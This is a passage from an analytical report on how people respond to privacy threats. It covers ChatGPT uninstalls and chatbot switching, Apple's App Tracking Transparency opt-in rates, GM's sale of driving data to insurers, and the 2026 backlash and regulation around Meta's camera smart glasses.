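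The importance of a 295% rise in uninstalls depends on how many people normally uninstall the app. According to Sensor Tower, average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 were three times their level in the previous 30 days. The extra uninstalls over those four days equaled about eight ordinary days' worth, and ChatGPT had been growing despite its ordinary daily uninstalls. After the backlash, it still had 250.5 million daily users on phones worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. By November, it had about 300 million more weekly users than in late February.

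ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the backlash. There could also have been a lasting loss in the United States, where most of the anger seems to have been, that isn't visible in the worldwide total. Most of those who left in protest probably switched to another chatbot, since a rival's downloads jumped on the same days. App-store totals don't track individuals, so they don't show how many people switched, how many gave up chatbots, and how many deleted the app but kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

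Many people may also have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Just before the dispute, 6% of American adults used Claude, or about 12% of chatbot users, according to Gottfried and colleagues at Pew. In June, 34% of the AI users in Zou's survey had used it in the past month. ChatGPT's share barely differed between the two surveys, at about 90% and 86%. This comparison probably exaggerates Claude's rise, because Zou recruited people from an online research panel, and they may have been keener to try several assistants. They were also much more likely than Pew's chatbot users to use Google's Gemini.

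This may also have been only partly a privacy protest. Some people may have feared that the government would use ChatGPT for surveillance, but others objected to autonomous weapons, disliked the administration or admired Anthropic for standing up to it. People could have held these views without worrying about their own chats. The episode is good evidence that users will switch quickly when a rival is easy to access and news coverage directs them to it, but weaker evidence that they would do so over an ordinary change in a privacy policy.

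In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher, but 58% of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7% on Claude. Most people who hadn't used Claude didn't rank it among their three most trusted assistants, so a good record may do little to attract people who have never tried it.

Several governments barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices in 2025 over fears about the security of its data. In Zou's survey, 9.7% of American AI users had used it in the past month, though under 1% relied mainly on it. A single survey can't show whether that share was growing, but DeepSeek did about as well as Perplexity, an American assistant that faced no such bans. About 45% of users had heard of DeepSeek and 47% had heard of Perplexity, and roughly 22% of those who had heard of each had used it in the past month. DeepSeek may have lost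 some users because of the warnings, since it might otherwise have been more popular than Perplexity, but they clearly didn't stop everyone from using it. One man interviewed by Cao and colleagues used DeepSeek more than once a day, more than any other assistant, yet refused to use Elon Musk's chatbot Grok because he had read that it sold people's information.

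## Refusing in the settings: location and app tracking

Instead of deleting an app because they object to one thing it does, phone owners can usually keep it and deny it their location or the code that advertisers use to recognise their phone. How many people refuse depends heavily on how they are offered the choice. Under one scheme for refusing targeted ads, well under 1% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) went to people who had refused, while under another most did.

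### An icon and a question

The American advertising industry launched the first scheme, AdChoices, in 2010. Ads carried a small icon that led to a website where people could opt out of ads based on their browsing. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) used records from an ad exchange, a marketplace where advertisers bid for space, and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out. These users tended to be more technically sophisticated, and opting out was more common in older and wealthier cities.

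Since April 26, 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) has required apps to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The user can choose "Allow Tracking" or "Ask App Not to Track", and Apple withholds the device's advertising identifier unless the user allows tracking. Before ATT, apps could read the identifier unless the user had turned on "Limit Ad Tracking" in the settings.

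*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) gives the best academic estimate of the effect. It uses data from a firm that bids for ad space on behalf of advertisers, covering about 30 billion impressions a day in 19 countries. (Koschella runs an advertising technology company.) In the United States, the share of impressions on Apple devices that advertisers could link to an identifier fell from 73% in April 2021 to 18% in the period from October 2021 to March 2022. The share on Android phones stayed at about 94%, so a general turn against tracking probably doesn't explain the fall on Apple devices.

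Kraft and colleagues also worked out where the trackable users went. An app can track someone only if that person is an adult, hasn't blocked tracking requests for the whole device, gets a request from the app, and accepts it. On March 31, 2022, the American figures for these four steps were

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

so 17% of impressions were trackable that day. Among adults, that works out as 46% who had blocked all requests, 32% who refused when an app asked, 4% whom the app never asked, and 18% who accepted. These shares count impressions, so people who see a lot of ads weigh more.

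On these figures, Apple's default under ATT protected only the 4% whom nobody asked, since the other 78% had refused. People often cite ATT as proof of the power of defaults, but its default mattered mainly because it gave app makers a reason to ask: they could get the identifier only from people who said yes. Under the old rule, asking could only lose them users who were already trackable. A chatbot company that wants to train its models on conversations has the same reason to leave the switch in the settings and not mention it.

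### Why the published rates disagree

Journalists and advertising companies have published ATT "opt-in rates" from 1% to 60%. *ATT Opt-In Rates*, which Bauer wrote for the trade site AdExchanger a few weeks after the launch, explains that most of the spread comes from using different denominators.

| What the rate counts | Share allowing tracking |
|---|---|
| Users of all apps, whether or not the app asked | 4–13% |
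| Users shown the request | about 37% on average, 1–60% for single apps |
| Ad impressions | 15–30% |

The lowest opt-in rates need the most careful interpretation. If someone blocks tracking requests for the whole device, the phone reports a refusal to every app they open, including apps that would never have asked. One person who uses ten apps in a day can therefore count as ten refusals. *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate*, from the analytics company Flurry, gives the rate both for all apps and for apps that had shown the request.

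The rate among people shown the request has barely changed since. Adjust, which measures app advertising, put it at 35% in the second quarter of 2025. That is close to the 36% that Kraft and colleagues found for the United States, and compatible with their finding that only 17% of impressions were trackable. The share of all users who accept tracking is lower than 35%, because nearly half the adults had already blocked every request and the people still being asked were presumably more willing.

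### What else differed

The change of default cannot explain the whole gap between 0.23% and 78%. The best evidence is Apple's earlier setting, "Limit Ad Tracking", which was also an opt-out that users had to look for. By April 2021 it covered 21% of American impressions on Apple devices, roughly 90 times the AdChoices figure, even though tracking was on by default in both cases.

Ease of use may be one reason for the difference, since a single switch covered every app on the device. AdChoices refusals also tended not to last. The browser stored each one in a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy could erase it. In AdExchanger's *The State Of Opt-Outs*, the privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer called this a "boneheaded means of implementing consumer choice". The 0.23% may therefore leave out many people who had opted out at some point. The two figures also come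 from different years and different groups of people, and Apple spent much of the intervening time advertising its devices as private.

The jump from 21% to 78% is better evidence about the effect of asking, because the devices were the same and less than a year passed, but Apple changed the wording at the same time. The new request used the word "track", while Apple's request for its own advertising used the phrase "personalized ads" and described their benefits. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two styles. Of those shown the tracking request, 13% said they would accept, compared with 25% for Apple's friendlier one. The difference was similar whether the request came from a social network, a news channel or a shoe company.

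Two of the five researchers work for Meta, which sells personalised ads and had reason to object to Apple's wording. The answers were also hypothetical, and the two requests differed in layout as well as wording. Apple's wording halved acceptance and made people 9.2 percentage points more likely to believe, wrongly, that accepting would give the app their location. But three-quarters of people still refused when the request was about as inviting as Apple could make it.

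Cookie banners have produced very different results. Kraft and colleagues cite field experiments on a German shopping site in which 67% to 83% of the visitors who responded to a banner accepted cookies, although with some designs only 4% responded at all. A banner gets in the way of the page visitors want, and its designer usually wants them to accept. Apple wrote its own request and gives app makers little room to change it. As with the list of wallets at MIT, the way the options are arranged strongly affects the result, so the gap doesn't show that Germans like tracking on shopping sites and hate it on phones.

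Someone who tapped "Ask App Not to Track" also kept the same app at the same price. An app can't easily charge for refusal if its rivals don't, and few tried to recover the money in other ways. PPC Land reports a study by Kesler in which ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points, compared with apps in Google's store. People could therefore remove part of *C*, the perceived privacy cost in the privacy calculus, and give up almost none of the benefit. Their choices show which option they preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it.

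Judged by behaviour, about three-quarters of American iPhone use in early 2021 came from people content with tracking. A year later, the figure was less than a fifth. Preferences don't change that quickly, so at least one of these figures must be a poor measure of them. The later one seems better, because most of these people had at least seen a question about tracking, but the wording experiment is a reason not to treat 78% as the size of the objection.

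### What the refusals changed

People who refused tracking kept using their phones and apps, but companies earned less from them. Ads for trackable American users cost 51% more than ads for untrackable ones, and Kraft and colleagues estimate that ATT cut publishers' ad revenue from Apple users by 21%. The loss per ad was larger under AdChoices, where ads shown to people who had opted out brought in 52% less, compared with about 34% less for untrackable ads on Apple devices. But AdChoices opt-outs affected only 0.23% of impressions, so the total loss was about 0.12% of revenue, which advertising companies could ignore, unlike the loss from ATT.

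Users got less protection than the request might suggest, and they can't see how much tracking a refusal stops. A company can still follow people across all of its own apps, which favours companies that own many popular ones. Apple's rules forbid "fingerprinting", recognising a device by its combination of technical details, but some apps could still do it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared British apps from before and after ATT. Half of them (50.8%) contained the code for reading the advertising identifier in both periods, but only 24.7% declared that they might ask permission to track, so the rest could no longer read the identifier. Many apps still collected device information that could be used for fingerprinting.

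Apple could impose all this on other companies because it controls the phone. Most makers of AI products write their own permission requests and choose their own defaults. Microsoft made Recall, its screenshot-taking feature for Windows, opt-in, but only after an outcry.

### Location

Phones treat location as a separate permission with several levels. An app can have access to the phone's position always, even when it isn't open, only while someone is using it, or just once. Another setting limits the app to an approximate area. People can therefore refuse only the access an app doesn't need. A taxi app needs an exact position only while its customer is waiting for the car, and a weather app needs only an approximate area.

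For years, many people gave apps permanent access to their location and forgot about it. In 2019, Apple released an iPhone update that occasionally told users when an app had been using their location in the background, showed a map of the places recorded, and offered to restrict the app. Location Sciences, a company that checks location data for advertisers, told the trade press that most of the users it followed who installed the update had stopped background tracking altogether. That is one company's count, and the update also removed the "always" option from an app's first request for location access, so it is hard to say how much the maps contributed. Still, people withdrew permission they had already given when the phone showed them what the apps were recording. Kim and colleagues found a similar reaction to ads that disclosed the tracking behind them.

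Over the same years, millions of people started sharing their location on purpose. Life360, an app that puts family members on a shared map, reported about 80 million monthly users at the end of 2024, up from about 61 million a year earlier. Snap said in 2025 that more than 400 million people a month used Snap Map, which shows friends' locations, though users can view the map without appearing on it. Apple builds a similar service, Find My, into the iPhone.

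This growth doesn't show that people are indifferent to tracking, because a person can consistently want to share their location with a sister and refuse to share it with a weather app. Nissenbaum's contextual integrity would predict both choices. Someone who shares with a sister has picked the recipient and gets something for it, such as knowing that she is home safe. When a weather app records their movements all day, the benefit goes mostly to its maker and whoever buys the data.

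Both can happen inside one app, however. In December 2021 the news site The Markup reported that Life360 was selling its users' precise locations to data brokers. The company soon said it would end most of these sales. Parents had agreed to let the family see where a child was, and few can have expected the data to be sold to brokers. Life360 kept growing, but since it had changed the practice, its growth isn't evidence that users would have tolerated the sales. The user counts also include teenagers whose parents insist on the app and whose location sharing is hardly voluntary.

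### When privacy came built in

Most Germans did not install their country's official Covid-19 contact-tracing app in the middle of the pandemic, even though it was designed to protect privacy. The app, released in June 2020, used Bluetooth to exchange random codes with nearby phones. It did not record where anyone had been, and each phone checked for itself whether it had met the code of an infected person. By early 2021 people had downloaded it about 25 million times, which is a lot for a voluntary app in a country of 83 million. Contact-tracing apps come close to a test of whether privacy worries are the main thing keeping people from a useful product, because if they were, a version that protected privacy from the start should spread easily.

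*Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (Munzert et al., 2021) studied who installed such an app and what might persuade others to install it. The researchers combined a survey with records from participants' phones, so they didn't have to rely on people's own reports of whether they had installed the app. People at higher risk of severe illness were more likely to have it, while people more likely to be exposed to the virus were less likely. The researchers showed randomly chosen participants short videos that explained the app or encouraged them to use it, but the videos had very little effect. In a second experiment, payments of a few euros raised installation considerably.

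A few euros wouldn't persuade someone who saw the app as state surveillance to install it. The people who installed it for the money more likely had neither a strong objection nor a strong reason to bother. A contact-tracing app mostly benefits other people, by warning those its owner may have infected. *B* in the calculus was therefore small, and even a tiny *C* or a minute's effort was enough to stop them. This fits Meier and colleagues' finding that privacy concern mattered less when people saw more benefit in such an app.

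The experiment can't rule out a group of firm refusers. Its participants had all agreed to let researchers record which apps they used, and anyone too worried about surveillance to install the app would probably have declined to join the study. So the results are good evidence that privacy by design doesn't create demand, but only weak evidence of how many people would refuse a less private app.

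### The cars that reported their drivers

In all these cases people knew, or could find out, that there was something to refuse, but many General Motors (GM) customers did not know. GM's cars come with OnStar, a connected service that can call for help after a crash. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Complaint* against GM, dealers took buyers through a series of enrolment screens at the dealership. Buyers who tried to decline the first screen saw a warning that they would lose "all services", including automatic crash response.

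The second screen had a single pair of buttons for two unrelated features, so buyers could not accept alerts about matters such as tyre pressure and oil changes while declining Smart Driver. GM presented Smart Driver as a way for drivers to learn about their own driving and earn badges. It disclosed on the screen that it would use information about location, speed and hard braking, but not that it would sell it. The third screen, a summary of the buyer's choices, listed the alerts but not Smart Driver.

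GM sold the driving records to two data companies, Verisk and LexisNexis, which compiled reports on individual drivers for insurers. Some of the reports contained hundreds of entries. Many drivers learned of this only when an insurer turned them down or raised their premium and cited the report as a reason. One customer told GM, referring to the tracking, "Had I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it." The tracking would have been reason enough for this customer to decline the feature, though not the car.

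In March 2024 The New York Times reported that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. GM ended its agreements with Verisk and LexisNexis that month and closed Smart Driver in June. The Verisk contract dated from December 2016, so the sales had gone on for more than seven years without enough protest to stop them. Throughout that time, enrolment figures would have made Smart Driver look popular. *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the number of enrolled drivers in the millions.

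The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025 and made its order final a year later. The order bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and let them see their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of the collection. The consent requirement is similar to the one Apple imposed on app makers. If GM published the share of drivers who agree, it would be the first decent measure of how drivers feel about having their data collected and shared.

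States also penalized GM, which agreed in May 2026 to pay California $12.75 million and in October to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s Seat* (2026) estimates that GM had made about $20 million nationwide from Verisk and LexisNexis, so the penalties were more than 11 times that income. Californians didn't know enough to refuse, but the same investigation found that their premiums had not gone up, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates.

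GM sold location data as well as insurance reports. According to the FTC, a separate program recorded cars' exact positions every three seconds. It eventually ran on about nine million vehicles, and GM passed the data to companies that licensed it to others for uses such as analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. Some models from 2019 onwards had a setting that hid the car's location, but it was off by default and GM did little to publicise it. Nobody had told drivers about the collection, so they had no reason to look for the setting. The insurance data eventually led to a letter and a higher bill, but a driver whose route past a billboard was used in an advertiser's analysis received nothing, and so could care a great deal about privacy without ever having an occasion to refuse.

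## Pressure from bystanders: smart glasses

GM's customers could refuse the tracking once they found out about it, but people filmed by a stranger's smart glasses can't, because they have no account with the manufacturer and no settings to change. They lose some privacy and get none of the wearer's benefits, such as photos, music and hands-free answers.

In the privacy calculus, bystanders affect the wearer's decision only through *S*, the cost of social disapproval, and only if they show that they disapprove. For someone who wears camera glasses every day, the daily cost is roughly

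*S* = *n* × *q* × *r* × *k*

where *n* is the number of people the wearer meets, *q* the share who notice the camera, *r* the share of those who stare, complain or walk away, and *k* how much each reaction bothers the wearer. Suppose a wearer meets 100 people a day, and each of them would pay 5 cents not to be recorded. Recording them all costs them $5 between them. If a tenth of them notice the camera, one in fifty of those reacts, and each reaction bothers the wearer as much as losing $2, *S* is only 40 cents. Someone who gets a dollar's worth of use from the glasses each day will go on wearing them, although the bystanders lose five times as much as the wearer gains.

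A manufacturer can lower *S* by making the camera harder to notice. Halving *q* cuts the wearer's cost to 20 cents, even though the glasses record just as much. A bright recording light raises *S*, so a company competing for buyers has a reason to keep the light small.

A pub manager who bans smart glasses acts for all the customers, including those who never saw the camera or didn't dare complain. The ban also reduces *B*, the benefit, because owners can't use the glasses there, and anyone whose smart glasses have prescription lenses needs to bring a second pair.

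Surveys show that many people dislike smart glasses. A leaflet from Poland's privacy regulator, UODO, cites a French survey from January 2026 in which 67% of respondents considered them a threat to privacy. *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* describes a 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians. Owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users worried about privacy breaches and social disruption. This split could arise because owners get the benefits while others put up with the drawbacks, or because people with such worries don't buy the glasses. These surveys don't show whether disapproval changes what people buy or wear.

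### Google Glass

People often cite Google Glass as a product that failed because bystanders objected to it. It was a headset with a camera and a small display above the right eye. Google sold it to selected early users for $1,500 from 2013, opened sales to the American public in 2014, and stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015.

Creative Good's *The Google Glass feature no one is talking about* (2013) argued that almost everyone was overlooking the experience of people other than the user. Some bars and restaurants banned the device, critics called its wearers "Glassholes", and in 2014 Google advised users not to be "creepy or rude".

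Bystanders could not tell whether a Glass wearer was listening to them or filming them, which may be part of why wearers seemed creepy. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Google on Glass privacy*, Google's team argued that a wearer would have to stare at someone to record them. Steve Lee, the product director, said people would know when a wearer was paying attention to them. But people look at each other in any conversation, so a wearer's gaze did not show whether they were filming.

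Glass had other problems that could have made it fail. The battery ran down quickly, and a phone did most of the same things better. Few people probably thought it was worth $1,500, so privacy concerns could have stopped only a few from buying it.

The effect of Glass's looks is harder to separate from the effect of privacy concerns. Glass didn't look like ordinary eyewear, so wearers looked odd and people nearby noticed the camera. Some potential buyers may have feared ridicule, and others may have feared being accused of filming people. Both fears raise *S*, so we can't separate their effects using sales figures.

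Google kept selling Glass to businesses until 2023. In a factory it had an obvious use, such as showing instructions to a worker whose hands were full. The employer paid for it, workers didn't need to look fashionable, and the bystanders were mostly colleagues. Because all of Glass's problems were smaller at work, its longer survival there doesn't show which of them had mattered most to consumers.

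### Meta's Ray-Bans

Objections from bystanders do not cause all camera glasses to fail. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica introduced Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2023. They have a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant, but they look much like ordinary Ray-Bans and cost a fraction of what Google Glass did. Meta shipped 7.4 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026), which uses estimates from the research firm Omdia.

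This comparison suggests that price, looks and usefulness contributed a great deal to the failure of Glass. Bystanders may still have mattered, because the ordinary look of Meta's glasses also makes the camera harder to notice. Meta may have sold so many partly because fewer people noticed the camera and could object to it.

Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of AI glasses at 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 127% from a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million of them. The growth rate and Omdia's total of 8.7 million for 2025 imply the following half-yearly figures.

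| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI glasses shipped | about 1.9 million | about 6.8 million | 4.2 million |

On these figures, shipments more than doubled in a year but fell by nearly 40% from one half-year to the next. Some fall is normal after Christmas. Omdia called the 4.2 million a record, but it can only be a record for a first half, unless Omdia has since lowered its count for 2025.

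Another research firm, Counterpoint, found that shipments rose instead. Its count for the first half of 2026 was 263% higher than a year earlier, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Glasses without a display, which made up 96% of the total, were up 22% on the second half of 2025. The firms define the category differently, according to virtual.reality.news, which also notes that shipments are not confirmed sales or evidence that anyone wears the glasses after the first week.

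The first clear sign of a slowdown came in October 2026, when EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue from wearables grew by 20% at constant exchange rates. Revenue rose to €486 million from €402 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses had grown faster earlier in the year, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. The size of the slowdown is unclear because the story gives no earlier growth rates and EssilorLuxottica had not previously published its wearables revenue separately.

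The wearables figure also includes Nuance Audio, a line of glasses that work as hearing aids. Suppose, for illustration, that Nuance Audio brought in €20 million in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue from AI glasses then grew by 22% if Nuance Audio's revenue stayed the same, but by only about 12% if it tripled to €60 million.

### The backlash of 2026

Some of the bad news concerned owners' privacy as much as bystanders'. Early in 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on contractors in Kenya who reviewed footage from the glasses to train Meta's AI. They had seen bathroom visits, bank details and people having sex, according to GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR*. A class action in the United States and formal questions from members of the European Parliament followed. The report resembled the 2019 reports about smart speaker recordings, except that these contractors watched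 as well as listened. It gave owners a reason to worry about privacy in their own homes, which raises *C*, the perceived privacy cost, rather than *S*.

In February The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, a little over four years after it closed Facebook's face-recognition system. Two Harvard students had already shown in 2024 that they could identify strangers by connecting Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face search engine. Face recognition would make the glasses much worse for bystanders, because a wearer could learn their names as well as film them.

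Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported in July that online criticism was affecting whether and how owners wore their glasses. This is the most direct evidence of bystander pressure, and sales figures would miss it because they include glasses that owners no longer wear. But it comes from a magazine feature rather than a survey, so it can't show how many owners changed their habits.

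The reaction was especially strong in Britain. By August, pubs, restaurants, theatres, private clubs and courtrooms had banned the glasses, which critics called "pervert glasses", according to TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons — patchwork bans won't fix the Meta glasses' privacy crisis*. Activists took over London billboards, and some people called for an end to sales. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) lists Wetherspoon, one of the country's biggest pub chains, among the venues that restricted the glasses.

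Some bans have motives other than the unease of ordinary bystanders. According to Eunews, the courts feared that someone might record testimony or photograph witnesses, and cinemas considering a ban were worried about film piracy as well as privacy. Whatever the reason for a ban, owners still have to take the glasses off.

In Germany, the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and other eyewear companies. A complaint like this puts pressure on the companies directly and could affect what they sell even if no customer feels embarrassed.

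### From house rules to law

On October 5, Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in some places. The ban could cover schools, playgrounds, health facilities and gyms with changing rooms, and might extend to parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres, according to ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026). The government does not want a total ban and is considering exceptions for vulnerable groups. It plans to appoint experts to advise on permanent rules, but has given no date for the bill.

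A week later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). It warns that people may change their behaviour because they feel watched, even when they can recognise the glasses. They may act less spontaneously and conform to what they think others accept. No single recording causes this harm, so a bystander would have trouble suing anyone over it.

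The statement also explains why existing law gives bystanders little recourse against wearers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a wearer who films a stranger and shows the video only to a friend, though other laws could still apply. If the wearer posts the video on a public account, the GDPR applies. The stranger can't know at the time what the wearer will do with the video. The stranger also usually doesn't know who the wearer is, which the privacy group NOYB mentions as an obstacle to enforcing people's rights.

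When a manufacturer's AI analyses an image from the glasses to answer the wearer's question, the manufacturer may be responsible for the data of everyone in the picture. The EDPB says that such a company should not rely on wearers to inform the people around them. It recommends noticeable lights or sounds during recording, limits on continuous recording and livestreaming, blurring of bystanders, and restrictions in sensitive places. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) notes that this guidance is not binding.

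Meta's glasses already have a recording light, and Meta says the camera stops working if someone covers the light. But Hamburg's privacy regulator concluded that the light was not a reliable warning, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. Whether a bystander sees it depends on distance, angle and ambient light. On the second-generation model, it doesn't come on when the wearer asks the assistant about their surroundings, so bystanders can't be sure the camera is off when the light is off.

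Lawmakers have responded differently to smart glasses. In late September, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have penalised people for using them to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on the glasses. But Soares (2026) explains in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states also support changes to the GDPR that could make it easier for companies to train AI on the footage. One proposed change would remove people's unconditional right to object, so Europeans could end up less protected from manufacturers while being better protected from wearers.

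### Why growth slowed

Norway's announcement and the EDPB statement came in October, too late to have reduced third-quarter sales. The reports about contractors and face recognition came early in the year, and first-half shipments still more than doubled from a year earlier. Of the events in the backlash, the summer's online criticism and British bans are the most likely to have reduced third-quarter sales.

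The British bans alone probably had a small effect. If Britain accounted for a tenth of worldwide sales, halving British sales would reduce the total by only 5%. The online criticism could have had a larger effect, because potential buyers in any country could see it and imagine being stared at, even if they never encountered a ban.

A tougher comparison with 2025 probably explains part of the slowdown. By Omdia's count, companies shipped over three and a half times as many AI glasses in the second half of 2025 as in the first, helped by new Oakley and second-generation Ray-Ban models. If they shipped 4.2 million in the second half of 2026, as they did in the first, yearly growth would fall from 127% to about minus 39%, even though the pace of shipments hadn't changed. The third quarter was probably less affected than the fourth will be, since much of the 2025 surge came with the holiday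 season. Analysts at the broker Bernstein, quoted in the Reuters story, cite the tougher comparison to explain EssilorLuxottica's caution about the fourth quarter, not the slowdown in third-quarter sales.

Some buyers may also have been waiting for new models. Meta announced its third-generation Ray-Bans about a week before the quarter ended, and anyone who expected them had a reason to put off buying the old ones. Others may have been waiting for Google's glasses. If so, sales should recover once the new models are in the shops, whereas lasting disapproval would keep sales down.

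Tight household budgets are another possible explanation. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* covers a broader market that includes virtual-reality headsets. Shipments in that market fell by about a quarter in both the United States and Western Europe in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC says rising American prices put pressure on spending on expensive devices. North America and Western Europe together accounted for 67% of smart-glasses shipments in late 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025*. But Meta still reported strong growth in AI glasses in the second quarter of 2026, so tight budgets would have had to affect glasses sales later than headset sales.

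Forecasts don't help much in estimating what sales would have been without the backlash. Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026*, published in September 2025, predicted 5.1 million shipments for 2025, but Omdia later counted 8.7 million. An error that large could hide the effect of a very successful boycott, or make it look as if there had been one. Early in 2026 Omdia expected more than 15 million shipments for the year, which would require almost 11 million in the second half. If the total falls short, the gap could be due to forecast error rather than the backlash.

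Meta's share of the market slipped from 85.2% in 2025 to 81.3% in the first half of 2026. Objectors may have switched to other brands, but competitors also had more products to sell. The backlash probably reduced Meta's sales somewhat, since owners and would-be buyers could hardly avoid hearing about it. But the sales total combines all countries and mixes glasses with hearing aids, so we can't tell whether the loss was 1% or 15%.

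EssilorLuxottica's shares lost nearly half their value in the year before the October results. Analysts attributed the slump partly to worries about privacy and sales of the glasses, and also mentioned the company's governance. A falling share price gives managers a reason to respond to objections before customers leave, even if the fear of lost sales is exaggerated. The shares rose by about 14% after the results, as strong sales of ordinary eyewear outweighed the slowdown in smart glasses.

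### Removing the camera, or adding rules

At the end of September, Meta and EssilorLuxottica announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, glasses with speakers and an AI assistant but no camera. The companies' explanation was that audio is still the most-used feature of the camera glasses and that the new pair, at 43 grams, is the thinnest and lightest in the range (EssilorLuxottica, 2026). Reuters presented the expected launch as part of a balancing act over privacy, and leaving out the camera looks like a concession to bystanders. EssilorLuxottica's chief executive said the companies had worked on such products for years, so development must have started before the 2026 backlash, but the backlash could have influenced the timing or the marketing.

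At the same event, the companies also announced the third-generation camera model and said they would expand to ten more markets, including Poland, Portugal and Thailand. Bystanders benefit from the audio pair only if someone who would have worn a camera chooses it instead.

Removing the camera from smart glasses still leaves the microphones. The EDPB warns that some smart glasses can pick up background conversations that the wearer isn't part of. A critic quoted by TechNewsWorld says a rival's camera-free glasses have four always-on microphones and send recordings to companies not named in the privacy policy.

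Google has kept the camera and added restrictions. Its new glasses, which use its Gemini assistant, go on sale on December 10, 2026, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that covering the recording light blocks the camera. Google also removes faces from images during AI requests, encrypts data and restricts real-time face recognition. Google tells wearers on a set-up screen not to record people without permission, film in sensitive spaces, or cover or damage the light, according to GadgetBond's *Google details privacy safeguards for its AI smart glasses* (2026).

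These measures protect bystanders from different risks. Removing faces limits what Google's AI can learn about someone who walks past. It does little to stop a wearer who wants a video of that person, since few people would buy a camera that blurred every face in their photos. The set-up screen addresses the wearer, but a voyeur can quickly tap through it. Someone who notices the light at least knows they are being recorded, but they still have to confront a stranger or leave.

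Google may also get little credit for being more careful. A doorman who wants to keep out hidden cameras is unlikely to learn which brand's light is harder to disable, so a ban on smart glasses will probably cover Google's too. One brand's bad reputation can hurt sales for all of them. This gives manufacturers a reason to support common standards, but weakens each company's incentive to pay for better protection than its rivals offer.

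### What sales of camera-free glasses could reveal

Selling nearly identical glasses with and without a camera should make the objection to cameras easier to measure. Suppose shops would have sold 100 pairs of camera glasses if there were no audio model. If they now sell 100 camera pairs and 20 audio pairs, the audio model has attracted 20 new customers, and the camera may have kept them away before. If they sell 80 camera pairs and 20 audio pairs, adoption hasn't changed, but a fifth of buyers have chosen the model without a camera.

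Even then, researchers would need to know why people chose the audio pair. Some buyers may choose it because it is lighter or because they only want music and calls. Others may pick the camera model because they prefer its frames, since the audio pair comes in only two styles. To isolate the effect of bystanders, researchers could compare places with more and less hostility to camera glasses. If the audio pair took 30% of sales in cities where many venues ban camera glasses and 15% in similar cities without bans, at the same prices, its weight would not explain the difference well.

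If Norway's parliament passes the temporary ban, researchers could run a similar test by comparing the change in Norwegian sales with the change in Sweden or Denmark over the same months. This would measure the effect of a law rather than of bystanders' stares and complaints. The test would work best if the law exempted glasses without a camera, but Norwegian authorities have not yet decided which devices to include.

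Sales of the audio pair could still understate how much buyers care about other people's reactions. The glasses look like the camera model from a distance, so a bystander worried about a hidden camera may react the same way to both. Someone who buys the audio pair to avoid trouble may still have to persuade a doorman that it can't film. If would-be buyers expect this, they may buy neither model. Weak sales of the audio pair would then reflect strong pressure from bystanders rather than buyers' indifference to it.

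## Public outcry that made companies retreat

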